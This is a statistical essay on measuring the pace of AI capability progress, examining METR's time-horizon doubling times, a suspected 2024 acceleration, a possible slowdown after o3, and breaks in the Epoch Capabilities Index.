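As on any benchmark, an unusually easy or hard sample of tasks shifts every model's results, so much of that error cancels when an analyst compares two models. But if one model has lucky runs or happens to suit a few heavily weighted tasks, that error is independent of the other model's and makes the comparison wrong.

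If two models' log horizons have standard errors *s*₁ and *s*₂, and the errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the standard error of the difference is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{diff}}=\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2-2\rho s_1s_2}$$

The published intervals imply standard errors of about 0.5 doublings for Opus 4.5 and 0.9 for Opus 4.6. The estimates are 1.3 doublings apart. If their errors were independent, the standard error of that gap would be 1.05 doublings, and the gap would be far from significant. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, the standard error would fall to 0.61 doublings, making the gap barely significant. These figures are approximate because the intervals are asymmetric.

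Analysts have to estimate the actual correlation from the data. They can repeatedly draw a random set of tasks, refit both models on that same set and record the difference. METR's published intervals don't show the correlation, because METR resamples separately for each model. Kwa says the error bars for comparisons are only "a bit smaller", so the correlation may be well below 0.8. He advises against caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

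For the same reason, a model's confidence interval is the wrong measure of scatter around the trend line, because it includes error that moves neighbouring models together and so adds little to the scatter. The earlier table of waiting times included a scatter of one doubling because Opus 4.6's interval is so wide. If neighbouring models share 80% of that variance, the independent scatter is about 0.4 doublings, and detecting a slowdown would take about 40% less time than the table shows.

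The confidence interval also doesn't include the scatter that arises because some models really are better or worse than the trend predicts for their release date. More precise measurement by METR wouldn't remove this scatter, so the total scatter should be estimated from the distances between the points and the fitted line. The interval is still the right range for a claim about one model's horizon, such as whether it exceeds eight hours.

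The private-task result is an example of an error that doesn't cancel. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and the full suite puts its time horizon 1.3 doublings higher, which implies a doubling time of 1.9 months. With private tasks only, Opus 4.6's horizon falls to 7 hours 11 minutes. If Opus 4.5's horizon changes by no more than 10%, as was typical, the doubling time becomes 3.6 to 6 months. The same pair of models could therefore suggest either a doubled pace or no change, depending on 34 tasks.

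Even errors in the task sample are shared mainly by models of similar ability. GPT-4's horizon of about four minutes depends on tasks that take minutes, while the Opus models' horizons depend on tasks that take hours. An error in the long tasks therefore raises or lowers only the recent end of the trend. Barry's noise correction follows this pattern and makes little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5.

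Errors in METR's task times could make steady progress look like a speed-up followed by a stop. Suppose the times are correct up to four hours and twice the true value beyond that. A model series whose true horizon grows from 4 hours to 8 in four months would appear to grow from 4 to 16, with a doubling time of two months. If METR then added accurately timed longer tasks and retired the faulty ones, the measured horizon would stay at 16 hours over the next four months while the true horizon doubled from 8 to 16.

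The regularization mistake also made the trend look steeper. If it raised the newest model's estimated time horizon by a third of a doubling and left the estimate for a model from a year earlier unchanged, a true doubling time of 4 months would have appeared as 3.6 months. The actual effect could have been slightly larger, because the mistake also lowered the estimates for the weakest models.

Other faults shift the level of the estimated horizons and have almost no effect on their trend. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* allows for some tasks being much harder than others of the same length. This cuts the 80% horizons by roughly a factor of ten, but changes forecasts of when horizons will reach a given length by no more than about a year. A tenfold error is serious for someone deciding whether to trust a model with a two-hour job, but it would not create a false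 slowdown if it applied equally to every model.

### Above 16 hours

On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time. It placed the model "at the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks." The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, and that METR therefore gives no precise estimate above that point. None of the tasks is longer than 30 hours.

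With so few long tasks, one result can matter a great deal. If a model passes three of the five instead of two, its success rate on them rises from 40% to 60%. On a curve as shallow as Opus 4.6's, that difference corresponds to two doublings of the horizon, or eight months of progress. The rest of the suite reduces this effect, but only by making the estimate depend on shorter tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve.

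METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the new suite as nearly saturated within weeks of its release. Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours was less than half a doubling below the suite's limit, so at a four-month doubling time, models would reach the limit in less than two months.

Once models exceed the longest time horizon a test can measure, the way an analyst handles the missing values can make steady progress look like a slowdown. Suppose the limit is 16 hours and the best model's horizon keeps doubling every four months after reaching it. Eight months later the best model has a horizon of 64 hours, and recording it as 16 puts it two doublings below the trend. Leaving out every model above the limit is also misleading, because the only new points would then come from weaker models.

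A time horizon above the 16-hour limit is accurately recorded as "more than 16 hours", which statisticians call a censored observation. This entry can be evidence against a complete stop in progress if the record was below 16 hours when the stop supposedly began. But once the best models are all above the limit, a halved pace and a doubled pace produce the same entries, so the test cannot distinguish them.

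METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, extends the measurements with new tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR estimates that some of these would take people far longer than the old tasks, and others are more open-ended. Longer tasks remove the immediate limit but make the measurements rely more on estimated human times.

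The relationship between human time and difficulty for AI may also be different in the new range. Nguyen and Fithian warn that this range could contain another flat stretch, like the one between 2 and 30 minutes, or an unusually steep one.

Testing older models on the new tasks is the best protection against mistaking the effect of a new suite for a change in the rate of progress. When METR introduced its previous suite in January 2026, it re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, and most of the new horizons fell within the old confidence intervals. That is too weak a test for detecting a break. If the new suite raised every recent model's horizon by half a doubling, each could still fall within its old interval, and joining the old and new measurements would add two months of progress that never happened.

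## METR's doubling time and the suspected break in 2024

In March 2025, METR estimated that the time horizon of the best AI models doubles about every seven months. In January 2026, it estimated a doubling time of under three months for models released since the start of 2024. If both estimates are right, progress became more than twice as fast, but some of the difference comes from a new set of tasks, and all of it depends on which model the trend line starts from.

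### The first estimate

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* fitted a line to 13 models released between 2019 and early 2025 and found a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249. Using the 80% horizons gave 213 days, and changing the task weights or the fitting method made little difference.

METR first measured only nine models, from 2023 and 2024, on tasks that take people a minute or more. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet added, the doubling time was 191 days, but only two of the models came from 2023. The 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of about three months, or 104 days on the full suite. METR decided that a trend so sensitive to its start date was a poor basis for forecasts, so it wrote 66 tasks lasting a few seconds each to measure older models and extend the trend back to 2019.

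METR wrote that progress may have sped up in 2024, because o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were above the long-run line. It called the gap "difficult to distinguish from noise", which was a fair judgement. If the seven models from 2024 were evenly spread over nine months, with a scatter of half a doubling, their slope of 0.29 doublings a month has a standard error of 0.063. The long-run slope is 0.14, with a standard error of about 0.014, so the two differ by 2.3 standard errors. That would be significant if the break date had been fixed in advance, where the threshold is 1.96. But METR noticed the change by looking at the data, and the threshold for a date found by searching is 2.95.

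A second benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, is poor evidence for the faster pace. Horizons on it doubled about every 70 days from late 2023 through 2024, but METR found that its own contractors took longer on the easiest problems than the benchmark's annotators had estimated. These low estimates make weak models' horizons too short and the slope too steep.

### Lopsided intervals

A doubling time is one divided by a slope, so its uncertainty is usually lopsided. A slope of 0.25 ± 0.1 doublings a month gives a doubling time of 4 months, with an interval from 2.9 to 6.7 months. If the uncertainty in the slope is ±0.2, the interval runs from 2.2 to 20 months. If the interval for the slope includes zero, the doubling time has no upper limit.

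The same error in the slope produces a wider range of doubling times when progress is slow. An error of 0.05 doublings per month in either direction turns a 4-month doubling time into a range of 3.3 to 5 months, and an 8-month doubling time into a range of 5.7 to 13.3 months. Someone comparing these ranges might wrongly conclude that the second trend was measured less precisely.

Averaging doubling times gives wrong answers for the same reason. If horizons double every 3 months for one year and every 9 months for the next, the doubling time over the two years is 4.5 months, not the 6 months you get by averaging 3 and 9. It is safer to do all the tests and averages on slopes and convert to doubling times at the end.

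METR's interval for its first estimate is slightly skewed the other way, extending 41 days below 212 and 37 days above. The slopes in its bootstrap must therefore have been skewed themselves, with a longer tail of steep values.

### New models and new tasks

METR revised its suite in January 2026, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and changing 53. It then published doubling times for the old and revised suites and several start dates. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a newer figure of 3.6 months from METR's update of November 2026. The table also includes a Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data by an outside analyst. Where METR doesn't state the number of models on a line, the count comes from its descriptions of the data.

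| Published | Releases covered | Models | Tasks | Doubling time in days (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 13 | 170 | 212 (171–249) |
| March 2025 | 2023 to early 2025 | 10 | Longer tasks only | 191 |
| March 2025 | 2024 | 7 | 170 | 104 |
| January 2026 | 2019 to November 2025 | 17 | 170 | 196 (162–223) |
| January 2026 | 2019 to November 2025 | 14 | 228, with old estimates for three models | 196 |
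| January 2026 | From 2023 | 14 | 170 | 165 (129–211) |
| January 2026 | From 2023 | 11 | 228 | 131 (107–161) |
| January 2026 | From 2024 | 12 | 170 | 109 |
| January 2026 | From 2024 | 9 | 228 | 89 |
| February 2026, Bayesian | From 2023 | – | 228 | 131 (113–155) |
| November 2026 | – | – | Longer suite | About 110 |

The rows for the old suite of 170 tasks show the effect of new models. Adding the models released between March and November 2025 changed the estimated doubling time for the full period from 212 days to 196, and the estimate since 2024 from 104 days to 109. The second comparison is more useful for judging the suspected break. If the fast pace of 2024 had been a fluke, the added models should have pulled the estimate back towards seven months, but it rose by only five days.

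The new tasks had a larger effect. They cut the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, and since 2024 from 109 to 89. The two suites cover slightly different models, but the doubling time falls by almost the same proportion when the models are the same. METR's comparison table gives old and new horizons for seven models, from the first GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5. A line through those seven has a doubling time of 174 days with the old tasks and 138 with the new ones.

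The trend since 2023 became steeper mainly because METR lowered its horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 that were already more than two years old. Those estimates fell by 35% and 57%, which accounts for about three quarters of the increase in slope. The rest comes from the newer models, such as GPT-5, whose estimate rose by 55%.

The intervals for the doubling time overlap, at 129 to 211 days for the old suite and 107 to 161 for the new one, but the overlap doesn't show that the change is only noise. METR explains that each interval allows for drawing an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two suites share most of their tasks. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and so measure a slightly different trend. An equal shift in the mix in the other direction would have made progress look about a fifth slower without any change in the models.

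### Testing the break

On the new tasks, the doubling time is 196 days for the whole period, 131 days from 2023 onward and 89 days from 2024 onward. Either a sudden break in 2024 or a gradual acceleration would produce this pattern.

Two analysts on the forum LessWrong compared a single line with two joined lines, using only the record-setting models in METR's data. One used AIC and the other BIC, and two lines scored better on both. The first analyst put the break in March 2024 for the 50% horizons and in April for the 80% horizons. The second repeated the fit thousands of times, leaving out a random fifth of the models each time. Half of the resulting dates fell between late February and early May 2024, and hardly any were later, but one in twenty was at the start of 2023 or earlier.

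These results are weaker than they look. With 17 models, a break needs less improvement in fit to be favored by AIC or BIC than to pass the searched-date test. Repeating the analysis with a fifth of the models left out doesn't provide independent evidence, because any two of the reduced data sets share most of their models.

A rough version of the searched-date test is more convincing. Suppose the 12 models that set records on the old suite since 2024 were evenly spread over 20 months, with a scatter of half a doubling around their trend line. Their slope of 0.28 doublings a month then has a standard error of 0.023. Even after allowing for uncertainty in the long-run slope of 0.14, the two slopes differ by about five standard errors, far above the threshold of 2.95. The long-run line also includes many of the fast models, so the real difference in pace before and after the break is probably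 larger.

The calculation assumes that deviations from the trend are independent. If they instead follow a random walk, with shocks of half a doubling from one release to the next, the standard error rises to 0.083 and the gap shrinks to 1.6 standard errors. A few lucky advances with lasting effects could then explain the fast period. METR's data make a change of pace likely, but the test can't rule out that explanation.

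The baseline before 2024 is also thin, consisting only of GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and two versions of GPT-4. METR didn't measure the first three again with its new suite. GPT-3 failed all the longer tasks, and METR assigned GPT-2 a zero on them, so both models' horizons depend on the 66 short tasks. METR's own staff set the human times for those tasks and excluded the time needed to understand the context, which the times for the longer tasks include. Including it for the short tasks too would probably lengthen the oldest models' horizons, which would make early progress look slower and the break larger.

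#### Where the line starts

Progress was unusually slow in the last year before the suspected break. On the new tasks, the first GPT-4 (March 2023) had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and GPT-4o (May 2024) had a horizon of about 5 minutes. That is half a doubling in 14 months, when the seven-month trend would have produced two doublings. Someone with these measurements in May 2024 might well have concluded that progress was slowing, just as the fast period was beginning.

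This flat stretch can change whether 2025 looks faster than 2024. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025 so far and 185 days for 2024, which would mean progress sped up. METR's own fit to the 2024 models gave 104 days, which would make 135 days a slowdown.

The start date probably explains most of the gap between 185 and 104. On the old suite, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 8.5 minutes, and GPT-4o, released six months later, had one of 9.2 minutes. Measuring growth from the best model at the end of 2023 includes those six months of almost no progress. A line through the models released during 2024 leaves out much of that time.

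#### Could the time scale have made the break?

Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Horizons should therefore grow unusually fast in that range, which is where the best models' horizons were when the trend appeared to speed up.

The flat range of the time scale may have exaggerated the speed-up of 2024, but it can't account for the two years of fast growth that followed. If it were the whole explanation, growth should have slowed again once horizons passed 30 minutes. From GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon rose from 5 minutes to 60, doubling every 80 days. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, it doubled every 113 days, or every 97 if measured to the later Opus 4.6. Growth was therefore a little slower above the flat range, but the difference is well within the noise, and the pace was still about twice that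 of the long-run trend. The flat range also doesn't explain why GPT-4's successors took so long to move through its first few minutes.

### The suspected slowdown after o3

In late 2025 some forum users suspected that the fast period had ended with o3 in April. On the old suite, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released seven months later on 19 November, had a horizon of 173 minutes in METR's comparison table, which is less than double o3's.

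METR's table has eight models from o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, four of which set records. A line fitted to all eight gives a doubling time of 7.0 months, and a line fitted to only the four record-setters gives 7.8 months, so the apparent slowdown doesn't come from the choice of models. It looks like a return to the seven-month trend.

The confidence interval is too wide to support that conclusion. The slope is 0.143 doublings a month. With independent errors and a scatter of 0.4 doublings, the 95% interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.27, or a doubling time between 3.7 months and 4.5 years. That range includes both a continued four-month doubling time and an almost complete stop. The users also picked o3 as the starting point after seeing the later results, so the interval should be even wider.

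Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and had a horizon of 289 minutes. Adding it to the other eight models shortens the doubling time from 7.0 months to 5.1. METR published the 289-minute measurement on 19 December. It removed much of the evidence for a slowdown, which had seemed strongest a month earlier.

Later results also point to a doubling time shorter than seven months. On the new tasks, o3 has a horizon of 121 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a horizon of almost 12 hours. Between those two models, the horizon doubled every 3.8 months. Using the lower estimate for Opus 4.6 from private tasks gives a doubling time of 5.3 months, which is still shorter than seven months but leaves room for a moderate slowdown compared with 2024.

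The evidence for a speed-up in 2024 is better than the evidence for a slowdown after o3 because it covers 20 months of results instead of seven and still held after new models were released.

### Four curves through the same data

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates the models' abilities, the difficulty of the tasks and the shape of the trend together, rather than estimating horizons separately and then drawing a line through them.

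A straight-line fit gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, equal to METR's 131 days, with a 95% credible interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months. If the model and its starting assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that interval. The interval is slightly too narrow because the reanalysis treats the human completion times as exactly known.

The reanalysis then fits three other curves: a quadratic, whose growth rate rises steadily; a power law, which can bend upwards or downwards; and a saturating curve, which levels off at a maximum ability. All four curves fit the results about equally well but give very different forecasts. The table shows each curve's predicted dates for a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years. The reanalysis includes the longer threshold because forecasts of automated programming use it.

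| Curve | One month (95% interval) | 125 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

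The measure of fit estimates how well each curve would predict results left out of the data. The four scores differ by at most about 6 points, too little to choose between the curves. This kind of score is usually calculated by leaving out one result at a time, such as one model's attempts at one task. The model's other results still determine its ability quite precisely, whatever the shape of the trend, so the scores are not very sensitive to that shape. Predicting all the results of models released later is a stricter test, and Epoch AI uses a test of this kind for its own index.

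Two of these curves could have shown a slowdown. The fitted power law bends upwards, which gives no support for slower-than-exponential growth. The saturating curve levels off, yet it fits about as well as the others. These results are compatible because a power law bends in the same direction throughout, so it can reveal a gradual slowdown spread over the whole period, while a saturating curve can stay almost straight until near the end of the data. The results therefore count against a long, gradual slowdown but can't rule out one that was only just beginning.

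The main comparison uses only models from METR's newer suite, which begins with GPT-4. When the reanalysis adds the older models, a bend appears around the middle of 2024 that a single smooth curve fits poorly, though the scores remain close. The reanalysis doesn't fit two joined lines to the full series, because each fit takes a long time to run, so it doesn't directly compare a sudden break with a smooth acceleration.

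Thomas Kwa of METR replied that most of the alternative curves would probably do badly on the full series from 2019. He expected the best two to be a straight line and a power law with a slight upward bend.

METR still prefers a steady exponential trend. On its time-horizon page, METR says that an exponential fits the models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than straight-line growth in hours or a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date. This is a good reason to reject those two shapes over that period, but not a reason to prefer one exponential to two joined ones or to a mild quadratic.

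METR rejects a logistic curve, which rises exponentially before flattening, partly because it has seen no sign of growth slowing down. That reason depends on having enough statistical power to detect a slowdown, and a recent one would be easy to miss. METR's stronger reason is that the early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling. The Bayesian reanalysis had the same problem when it tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, because the data hardly changed the starting assumption about that date.

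A simple exponential is a reasonable default when the data can't determine a more complicated shape, but its narrow confidence interval is misleading for long forecasts. Its interval for the date when the time horizon reaches 125 years is a little over two years wide and excludes the quadratic's central estimate.

### What newer measurements could show

Forecasts made before new models arrive are a better test of the pace than curves fitted afterwards. In January 2026, Cotra noted that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because the recent trend might be faster, she raised her median forecast to 24 hours and gave a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. By February, Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours.

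The old suite's estimates become unreliable above 16 hours, so it could not follow the trend much further. Kinniment and colleagues used longer tasks for the November 2026 update. Faisal, citing *The Information*, reports that models including GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

If that means a horizon of about 40 hours in early September, it can be compared with three trends that METR had already published. Starting from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours, the 212-day doubling time predicts about 14 hours, the 109-day one predicts 34, and the 89-day one predicts 51. The result is 1.5 doublings above the slowest forecast and between the other two. With a scatter of half a doubling for each model, that 1.5-doubling gap is 2.2 standard errors. The threshold of 1.96 is appropriate here because METR had published all three doubling times before GPT-6 Astra existed. The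 comparison is still rough, since "a working week" is not a precise estimate and the tasks have changed.

The reported doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, implies growth about a fifth slower than January's estimate of 89 days for models since 2024. The difference may not reflect a real slowdown, because the previous change of task suite altered the slope by about as much in the opposite direction, and the two figures may cover different periods. A fair comparison would use the same models and start date with both task suites.

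Even a much larger slowdown would be hard to see so soon. Suppose the doubling time went from 3.6 months to 7.2 when GPT-6 Astra came out. By early December the best models would be 0.4 doublings below the old trend, less than the usual scatter. With releases every two months and a scatter of half a doubling, a test that knew the old trend and the break date would take about eight and a half months, until late May 2027, to reach 80% power. With a scatter of a full doubling, it would take more than 13 months. The longer tasks are less likely to have measured human times, so the longer wait may be more realistic.

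The update also includes open-ended work that requires judgement. According to Faisal, no model met the required standard on this work. Tasks that every model fails, like tasks that every model passes, can't show a change of pace. The open-ended tasks will become useful for this when some models begin to succeed at them.

An analyst looking for a slowdown in METR's next results should choose the baseline before seeing them. If the doubling time over the coming year is 131 days, progress will have been about a third slower than the 89-day trend but 50% faster than the 196-day one.

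## The Epoch Capabilities Index and its April 2024 break

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best AI models began improving almost twice as fast in about April 2024. METR's time horizons seem to have changed pace in the same year, and if the two measures are independent, their agreement makes a real change much more likely. But more than half of the benchmarks in the first version of the index came out in April 2024 or later, so the apparent change could come partly from how the index joins old benchmarks to new ones.

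### Putting models and benchmarks on one scale

One benchmark can't cover many years of progress. Most benchmarks saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*. The forum post *A benchmark is a sensor* explains why it is hard to build one that lasts. If all the questions are about equally hard, the test can only separate models near that level. Spreading the same number of questions over a wide range of difficulty covers more models, but leaves few questions at each level, so the scores are noisy.

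The index combines many short-lived benchmarks instead. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, gives the formula for the score that model *m* should get on benchmark *b*:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\bigl(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* controls how steeply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. When *C* equals *D*, the expected score is 50%.

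The index sets its scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so they should score about 83% and 93% on WinoGrande. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 5, they should score 1% and 68%. The harder benchmark separates the two models much better, but its scores rise from 5% to 95% over only 1.2 units of capability, or about two years of progress.

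Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to put all the benchmarks on one scale. If a model has been tested on both an old benchmark and a new one, its two scores help to show how much harder the new one is. This allows comparisons between GPT-4-era models and current ones that were never tested on the same benchmark. The researchers used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and estimated every capability, difficulty and slope together. The estimates show a roughly straight upward trend of 0.55 units a year since 2023, which the formula doesn't assume because it doesn't include release dates.

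Epoch AI says the public index combines 41 benchmarks. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150, so one unit on the paper's scale equals about 24 points on the public index.

A single overall score doesn't show how a model's ability varies between skills. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall, 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering, while Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167 on software engineering. A different mix of benchmarks could therefore change which model ranks first.

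Old scores also change when Epoch AI updates the index. Lee gives Fable 5.1 an overall score of 164, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give it 166. The two-point difference equals about seven weeks of progress, so an analyst who combined scores from different versions could accidentally create a small break.

### How quickly could the index show an acceleration?

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* answers this with simulated data. A typical simulation has 30 benchmarks and 600 models spread over ten years. Capabilities rise in a straight line until 2027 and then faster, while the benchmarks keep getting harder at the old rate. The researchers test each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and discard scores below 5% or above 95%. They also add random error to the capabilities, with a standard deviation of 0.05 units, or about a month of progress at the real rate.

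The researchers then estimated the capabilities from the scores alone, as an analyst of real data would have to. They fitted a trend with one break to the best models, estimated the date of the break, and divided the slope after the break by the slope before it. They counted an acceleration as detected if this ratio exceeded a threshold.

At the baseline noise level, this rule detected a doubled pace within two to three months if all the models accelerated. Raising the noise eightfold, from half the baseline to four times the baseline, made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. The formula for waiting times predicts a factor of four, because the wait grows with the noise to the power 2/3. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter of them did.

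In the simulations, the size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference to how long it took to detect. By the same formula, a quadrupled pace should take about half as long to detect as a doubled one, and an eightfold pace about a quarter as long, but all three took nearly the same time. One possible reason is that noise often triggered the rule. Another is that when progress was very fast, models soon scored above 95% on the available benchmarks, and the researchers had discarded those scores.

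On average, the rule falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. The main text refers to a detailed analysis of false alarms in the appendix, but the appendix doesn't contain one. The appendix also lists different settings from the main text, including accelerations of 2.5 and 5 times instead of 2, 4 and 8. Readers therefore can't tell which false-alarm rate goes with the quick detection at baseline noise.

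Suppose there is a 10% chance beforehand that the pace has doubled, and the rule always detects a real doubling. In 1,000 such cases, the pace would have doubled in 100, and the rule would raise an alarm in all of them. It would also raise an alarm in 38% of the other 900, which is 342 false alarms. Only 23% of all alarms would therefore be correct. That share would rise to 44% with a false-alarm rate of 14%, and to 69% with the conventional rate of 5%.

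Even 23% is generous, because the rule may miss many real doublings. It compares the slope ratio with a fixed threshold, which the paper sets at 2 for the historical data, without accounting for uncertainty in the ratio. With years of data after a true doubling, the estimated ratio would be close to 2 and would exceed the threshold only about half the time. If the rule catches half of real doublings, an alarm raises the probability of a real doubling from 10% to just 13%, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to 8%.

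The researchers call their method "fairly *ad hoc*" and recommend it only for flagging possible accelerations to investigate further. That seems right.

#### Why a conventional test takes longer

The wait of two to three months is compatible with the longer waits calculated earlier for METR's time horizons. Ignoring the search for the break date, a one-sided test with a 38% false-alarm rate has 80% power when the true change is about 1.15 standard errors. The conventional 5% test requires 2.8, which makes the wait about 1.8 times as long, or roughly four to five months. The simulated noise is also about one month of progress, whereas the main example for time horizons assumed two. Doubling the noise lengthens the wait by another 59%, to between six and nine months. Detecting a halved pace instead of a doubled one lengthens it by 59% again, to between nine and fourteen months, because the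 change in slope is half as large.

The real index is less noisy than that example. Its record-setting reasoning models have a scatter of 1.2 points and came out about every 1.7 months between September 2024 and June 2026. If the old trend and the break date were known, a conventional test would reach 80% power about three and a half months after the pace doubled, and a little over five months after it halved. In practice a slowdown would take longer to detect, because records would become rarer and the analyst would have to estimate the old trend.

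### The break in the real data

The researchers applied their rule to real models and found a break in April 2024. The slope rose from 0.352 units a year to 0.689, a ratio of 1.95. This is just below the rule's threshold of 2, so the acceleration didn't count as a detection. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 reduced the ratio to 1.7 and moved the break to the middle of 2024.

| Analysis | Data | Break | Slope before and after | Ratio |
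|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | From 2023 | April 2024 | 0.352 and 0.689 units a year | 1.95 |
| The same paper, longer series | From 2019 | Mid-2024 | – | 1.7 |
| Epoch AI, joined lines | December 2021 to December 2025 | 8 April 2024 | 8.3 and 15.5 points a year | 1.85 |
| Epoch AI, separate lines | March 2023 to June 2026 | First reasoning models | 6.4 and 14.2 points a year | 2.2 |

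These estimates share most of their models and benchmarks, so their agreement says little about whether the break is real.

The third analysis gives enough detail for readers to check it. Epoch AI fitted two joined lines to 17 record-setting models, trying 5,000 possible break dates. The two-line fit had a lower AIC than a single line (43.6 against 48.8) and a lower BIC (47.0 against 50.4). Epoch AI converts the BIC difference into a Bayes factor of 5.7. That would raise the probability of a break from 50% to 85% for someone who had considered a break and a straight line equally likely.

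The result is similar under a test that accounts for searching for the break date. The AIC values imply an *F* statistic of about 10, which is between Andrews's 5% threshold of 8.68 and his 1% threshold of 12.16. His thresholds are for long series, and the correct ones for 17 models are probably higher. The break was therefore close to the usual threshold for significance in the data to December 2025.

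Later models provided stronger evidence against a single constant pace since 2021, which is now very hard to defend. Extended to 9 June 2026, the single line from that analysis predicted an index of about 157, while the two joined lines predicted about 163. Claude Fable 5, released that day, scored 162.5. Epoch AI had revised the index in the meantime, but most recent models' scores changed by only about a point, far less than the gap between the two forecasts.

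#### A stall before the speed-up

The old pace is less clear. Epoch AI's figure of 8.3 points a year is an average of two very different periods. The record rose by 22 points in the 15 months from December 2021 to the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. It then rose by less than one point in almost a year, until Claude 3 Opus came out in February 2024. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports this second period as GPT-4's record run at the top of the index.

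An analyst in February 2024 would have seen fast progress followed by a near-complete stop, just before the period of rapid growth began. But the early scores are too uncertain to say how fast progress was before the stall. GPT-3.5's 90% interval runs from 104 to 122, and Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* urges caution about all estimates from before 2023.

The comparison between reasoning and non-reasoning models has a similar weakness. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the non-reasoning line starts with GPT-4 and rises by 6.4 points a year. Refitting it without GPT-4 raises its slope to 10.8 and cuts the ratio of the reasoning slope to the non-reasoning slope from 2.2 to 1.3. Keeping GPT-4 but moving its score between the ends of its 90% interval, with everything else unchanged, gives ratios from 1.6 to 3.0.

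Leaving GPT-4 out isn't necessarily more accurate, because GPT-4 did set a record, and progress was slow in the following year. But non-reasoning models were already improving at about 11 points a year from February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model. Reasoning models have improved 3.4 points a year faster than that, a difference of about four standard errors if the scatter is independent. So the data support a further increase in the rate with reasoning models, probably much smaller than a doubling.

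Epoch AI's 90% interval for the date of the break runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, so it ends before the first reasoning models came out on 12 September. The earlier growth of non-reasoning models partly explains this early date. The rest may come from forcing the lines to meet, because a joined line must climb to the higher starting level of reasoning models before they appeared. When extended backwards, the separate lines in the September 2026 data cross in early February 2024.

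One wrongly dated score may also have pulled the estimate earlier. In the data to December 2025, Gemini 1.5 Pro has 132.3 points and is dated May 2024. The later data list two versions, one from May with 127.2 points and one from September with 132.7.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at about 1.0 units and the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at 0.6, although the 0.6 figure is unreliable. Many people nonetheless found the later step less impressive. The paper suggests that this may be because so many notable models came out between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

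### Eight curves and four measures

As with global temperature, the change may have been gradual. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes its single break as a simple scenario and suggests methods for more continuous changes.

In April 2026 Epoch AI compared eight possible trends on four measures: the index, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index built from WeirdML. The eight were:

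- one straight line
- separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models
- a line with one break, if BIC favored a break
- five smooth curves that can bend upwards: a straight line with a logarithmic term, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola

Epoch AI compared the trends using expanding-window validation. It fitted each trend to the data up to a certain date, predicted the later scores, added one observation and repeated the process. It judged the trends mainly by their prediction error over the next six months, which is usually high for curves with unnecessary bends. Epoch AI also removed observations one at a time, or in blocks for the daily data, to see which trends could plausibly have ranked first.

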